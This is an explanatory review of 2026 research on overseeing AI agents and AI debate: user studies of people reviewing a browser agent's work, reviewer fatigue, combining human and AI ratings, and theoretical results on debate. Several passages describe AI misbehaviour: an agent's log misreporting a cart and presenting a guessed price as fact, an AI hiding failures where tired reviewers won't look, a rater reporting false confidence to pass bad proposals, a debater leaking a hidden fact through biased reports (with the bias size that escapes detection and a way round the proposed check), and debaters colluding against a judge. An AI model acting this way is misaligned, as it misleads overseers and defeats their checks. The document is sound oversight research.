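*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. All worked for a large technology firm and had used AI agents before. They reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots.

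In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could step in whenever they liked.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. In the one failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the cart, but the cart held only two. The participant read the log and believed it.

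Participants also changed their minds about what they wanted. One noticed that they had received only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably enough. A fixed oracle is a poor model of people who choose their standard only after seeing the result.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task, each with links to screenshots. For each type of summary, participants judged two wrong results and one right one.

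| Summary | What it shows | Wrong results caught | Right results accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's actions in order | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short text with linked evidence | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | Requirements to meet and assumptions made | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The comparison is rough because each design came with different tasks. For some tasks, "not enough information" also counted as a correct verdict.

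In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the agent's usual display and linked each requirement to the actions behind it. Twelve new participants each judged four results with the usual display and four with the new one. The agent ran on GPT-5, a leading model at the time. The counts below are calculated from the study's averages.

| | Usual display | New display |
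|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong results accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right results rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display didn't help people catch more errors, but it made them more confident when they missed one. That rise in confidence is the only measured difference whose 95 per cent interval excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. People also took less time with the new display, but with so few participants, that could be due to chance.

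The display put a green tick next to every requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false. The researchers suspect these ticks made people overconfident. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

Voting would help judges like these only a little. If each of three people misses 46 per cent of errors, a majority of them will miss 44 per cent, even if their mistakes are independent. A judge in a debate has an easier job, ruling on a single step instead of a whole task, but these studies didn't measure how well people do that.

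### Why a sensible plan can hide a faulty step

In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong result often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Participants also caught the fewest errors with the flowchart, the design that shows the process most prominently.

Suppose the agent's plan for the aquarium is to look up the prices of tickets and passes, multiply the ticket prices by four visits, and subtract the price of the passes. In one run it finds the child's ticket price, but in another it can't find it and guesses 10 dollars too low, so the saving comes out 40 dollars too low. The plan is the same in both runs, so a reviewer who sees only the plan must give both the same verdict, however carefully they read it.

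The same is true of any summary that fits both a good run and a bad one. Someone who approves a plan in advance has even less information, because some choices come up only while the agent is working. For example, the aquarium's prices depend on whether the family lives in Washington State. The agent assumed it didn't, and only two of the 12 participants noticed.

A better summary would say that the agent had estimated a price. But if the agent writes the summary, the reviewer still relies on the agent's account. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a check should compare the goal with the observed state of the world, instead of asking the model whether it thinks it succeeded. Checking the pizza order this way would mean opening the cart.

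This is a problem for any tree of overseers in which those at the top see only summaries, because their verdict is no more reliable than the checks further down. Cross-examination avoids the problem if the record includes every step, since the challenger can point to the child's price and the judge can look for it on the aquarium's website. It fails if the record leaves out the unsuccessful search and presents the guess as a fact that nobody can look up.

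### When reviewing wears out the reviewer

The participants in these studies worked for an hour and knew that they were looking for errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people do worse when reviewing is their everyday job. Users who have approved many of an agent's permission requests stop looking closely at what they approve. According to a study the paper cites, experienced software developers also take shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

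In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem that she called an irony of automation. As a machine does more by itself, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared for the rare emergency that the machine can't handle.

The evidence for this is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues' sources on approval fatigue are a company's engineering post, a working paper, an online encyclopedia with no named author and a 2013 study of people supervising several unmanned vehicles. Their sources on the loss of skill are an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies and a working paper about brain activity in people who write essays with AI. These sources make the argument plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't estimate how quickly plan reviewers lose skill.

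Fatigue matters for any protocol that relies on repeated checks. If 1 per cent of quotations are bad, 300 random checks have a 5 per cent chance of missing every bad one, but only if the reviewer judges the last quotation as well as the first. If the reviewer instead recognises 95 per cent of bad quotations in the first hundred checks, 70 per cent in the second hundred and 45 per cent in the third, the chance of missing them all rises to 12 per cent.

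Developers may also use approvals as training data. If they reward an AI for plans that tired people approve, it may learn to write plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues add that an AI able to predict what an overseer won't inspect could hide its failures there. Random checks help somewhat, because the AI can't predict which lines the reviewer will read, or which ones they will read when tired.

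Proposed remedies include breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, making people record their own decision before they see the AI's, and planting known errors, as airports do when they test the people who screen luggage. Planted errors would let an overseer measure a reviewer's accuracy instead of assuming it. A reviewer who finds 12 of 20 planted errors catches about 60 per cent, so the overseer needs about 500 checks instead of the 300 that would be enough if the reviewer caught every error. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

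Mitchell and colleagues don't test these remedies on people who oversee agents, but they cite a 2021 experiment on "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept an AI's advice. The functions reduced overreliance, though users may like such systems less.

### Combining people's ratings with an AI's

If people and an AI rater make different mistakes, an overseer may do better by using both. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind by checking facts in AI-written answers. Combining the ratings according to the AI rater's confidence was more accurate than using either people or the AI alone.

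Suppose, for example, that an AI rater is confident about 70 of 100 claims and gets 95 per cent of those right, but only 60 per cent of the other 30. Suppose also that people get 80 per cent right in both groups.

| Who rates the claims | Claims rated correctly, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| People rate all of them | 80 |
| The AI rates all of them | 84.5 |
| The AI rates the 70 it is confident about and people rate the rest | 90.5 |

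The combination also reduces the number of human judgements from 100 to 30. But it would be no better than the AI alone if people also got only 60 per cent of the 30 harder claims right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that the method depends on people and AI making different errors and on having a way to exploit the difference.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The method is also risky if the AI rater acts to get bad proposals passed, since it could report high confidence in them. An overseer could guard against this by also sending people a random sample of the confident ratings.

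Jain and colleagues also gave people an AI assistant for checking facts, which made them more accurate overall. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, its confidence and an explanation, but they trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

This is a problem for debates in which the judge hears each side's opinion of the whole proposal, because the judge may adopt an opinion instead of checking it. Some AI judges adopted a critic's opinion in this way. Showing evidence without a verdict is one of the few remedies researchers have tested on people, though only for fact-checking. Cross-examination is close to this remedy, since it gives the judge a single step to check. But evidence can also mislead, depending on who selects it.

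### Steering a judge with true evidence

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who sets out to prove it also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Many different pieces of evidence would win the debate, so the debater picks those that hint at neglect.

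Suppose inspectors have found six serious faults, and any three are enough to prove the bridge unsafe. Each of the first three is twice as likely under neglect as under bad design, and each of the other three is twice as likely under bad design as under neglect. Together, the six faults favour neither explanation. A judge who starts undecided and sees only the first three will think neglect eight times as likely as bad design, which is a probability of 89 per cent.

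Every statement in the debate was true, and the judge was right to close the bridge. But a month later, the judge may fire the maintenance crew for something it didn't do. The other debater had no reason to mention the remaining faults, because they would only have strengthened the case that the bridge was unsafe.

Holland and colleagues model this by giving the debater two goals. The task objective is to win, and the latent objective is to have some other effect through the debate. The debater pursues the latent objective only as far as it can while still winning often enough. They apply the model to the version of doubly-efficient debate in which people's answers vary and the proposer states the probability of a yes at every step.

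The latent objective in their theorems is to reveal a hidden fact Q, which is either +1 or −1. An honest proposer estimates each probability by sampling and reports it. The biased one reports

estimate + Δ · Q

where Δ is a small number. If Q is +1, a yes becomes slightly more likely at every step, and if Q is −1, slightly less likely. No single answer reveals much, but a long record does.

The size of Δ that goes unpunished depends on K, the computation's sensitivity to people's answers. As long as Δ is below about 1/(2,400K), the biased proposer wins almost as often as an honest one. If T is the number of steps and h is the judge's initial uncertainty about Q in bits, the record reveals at least on the order of

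h · min(1, Δ²T)

bits about Q. For K = 1 and the largest Δ allowed, Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. The leak is therefore slow, but a computation long enough to need this protocol could easily have that many steps.

The theorem is only about what the record reveals. It doesn't show that a judge would notice the information or decide differently because of it. The proof also doesn't cover the false belief that the judge forms in the bridge example, because the information in the theorem is accurate.

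To limit the leak, Holland and colleagues let the challenger object if the proposer's last W reports are, on average, too high or too low. With W = 256, a proposer with the largest bias that previously went unpunished wins less than 1 per cent of the time, while an honest proposer with a true claim still wins at least 60 per cent of the time. The verifier must check 256 reports instead of one.

They proved this result but didn't test it on people, and they say it limits only the strategy they studied. A proposer could get around the check by adding Δ · Q at odd steps and subtracting it at even ones, so that the errors cancel out while the record still reveals Q. The check also wouldn't help with the bridge, where every report was accurate. In that case, the overseer could hold a second debate about the cause before acting on it.

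An AI can similarly mislead people without a debate. Holland and colleagues show that the choice between correct answers can carry information. Suppose four clinics have spare vaccine, either three in the north and one in the south or the other way round, and an AI must name one of them. If it picks at random, its answer points to the region with more of these clinics three times out of four. An AI that prefers one region could always name a clinic there and never give a wrong answer. A certificate that the answer is correct wouldn't reveal that preference.

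### Debaters who have to learn what the judge accepts

Lechner and colleagues study debaters who have to work out from verdicts alone how the judge decides. Whether the debaters succeed depends partly on how they are rewarded.

In one example, the debaters get the same yes-or-no question in every round. The proposer picks an answer and one of two arguments. The judge reaches the right verdict if the argument is sound, whatever the opponent says, but accepts the opponent's view if it is unsound. Suppose the opponent always agrees with the proposer. A proposer that makes its first choice at random has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the unsound argument. It then wins every round, so it has no reason to change. On average, at least a quarter of all answers are therefore wrong, however long training lasts.

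A proposer with the right answer and the sound argument wins every round, whatever the opponent does. Every opponent strategy therefore has the same worst case, so an opponent that tries to limit its worst-case losses has no reason to be less lazy. Lechner and colleagues fix this by not counting the rounds that the opponent could not have won. The opponent then does best by always objecting, and the proposer gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average before it finds the right answer and the sound argument.

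Even this reward can fail. In another example, one question keeps coming back, and its answer is unknown at first. The answer to every other question is no, but the proposer must choose between two arguments, only one of which is safe against a good opponent, and nothing it learned from earlier questions tells it which. In the worst case it loses half the rounds, and no strategy can guarantee better. A proposer that always flips a coin on the recurring question therefore has the best possible guarantee. But if that question comes up in every round, half of the proposer's answers are wrong, even though it could have learned the right one from a single verdict.

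Debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake here, because they reuse the first verdict on the recurring question. Opponents don't necessarily fail. A proposer that remembered the verdict would have an equally good guarantee, but the reward doesn't require it to remember.

Cooperation solves the learning problem by assuming that both AIs want to give correct answers, an assumption that debate was supposed to work without. If both AIs wanted to deceive the judge, what they learned together about the judge's standards would help them do it.

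### When the judge gets a few rounds wrong

To show how a few wrong verdicts can multiply the debaters' mistakes, Lechner and colleagues use an example with 4d possible arguments and one question that comes up in every round. If the answer is yes, exactly one of the arguments proves it, and if the answer is no, none does.

Cooperating debaters can try two arguments per round, so they need 2d rounds to try all 4d arguments. If they alternate between answering yes and no during those rounds, they give d wrong answers. For d = 10, they try 40 arguments in 20 rounds and give 10 wrong answers.

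If the judge overlooks the decisive argument the first k times it appears, the debaters can't rule out any argument until they have tried it k + 1 times. When k is 5, this takes 120 rounds, and they give 60 wrong answers instead of 10. Another strategy might do somewhat better, but Lechner and colleagues prove that every strategy gives on the order of dk wrong answers.

Learners who see the correct answers cope much better with mistakes in their feedback, since k false labels add only about k mistakes, plus some smaller terms. In a debate, the effect of each misjudged round can be multiplied by d. If d is 10 and the judge is wrong in 1 per cent of rounds, the debaters could keep giving wrong answers roughly 10 per cent of the time.

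Lechner and colleagues also give a method that limits the effect of the judge's errors. It runs 4k copies of the learner and takes the majority answer. In each round, one randomly chosen copy picks the arguments, and only that copy receives the verdict, so the k misjudged rounds can affect at most k copies. The expected number of wrong answers is at most 16dk. The method needs k in advance, so someone has to know roughly how often the judge will be wrong.

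These results are theoretical, and the lower bound comes from a problem built to be difficult, with a judge who errs at the worst possible moments. Real judges may sometimes err almost this badly. If the decisive argument is hard to follow, people may misjudge it every time it comes up.
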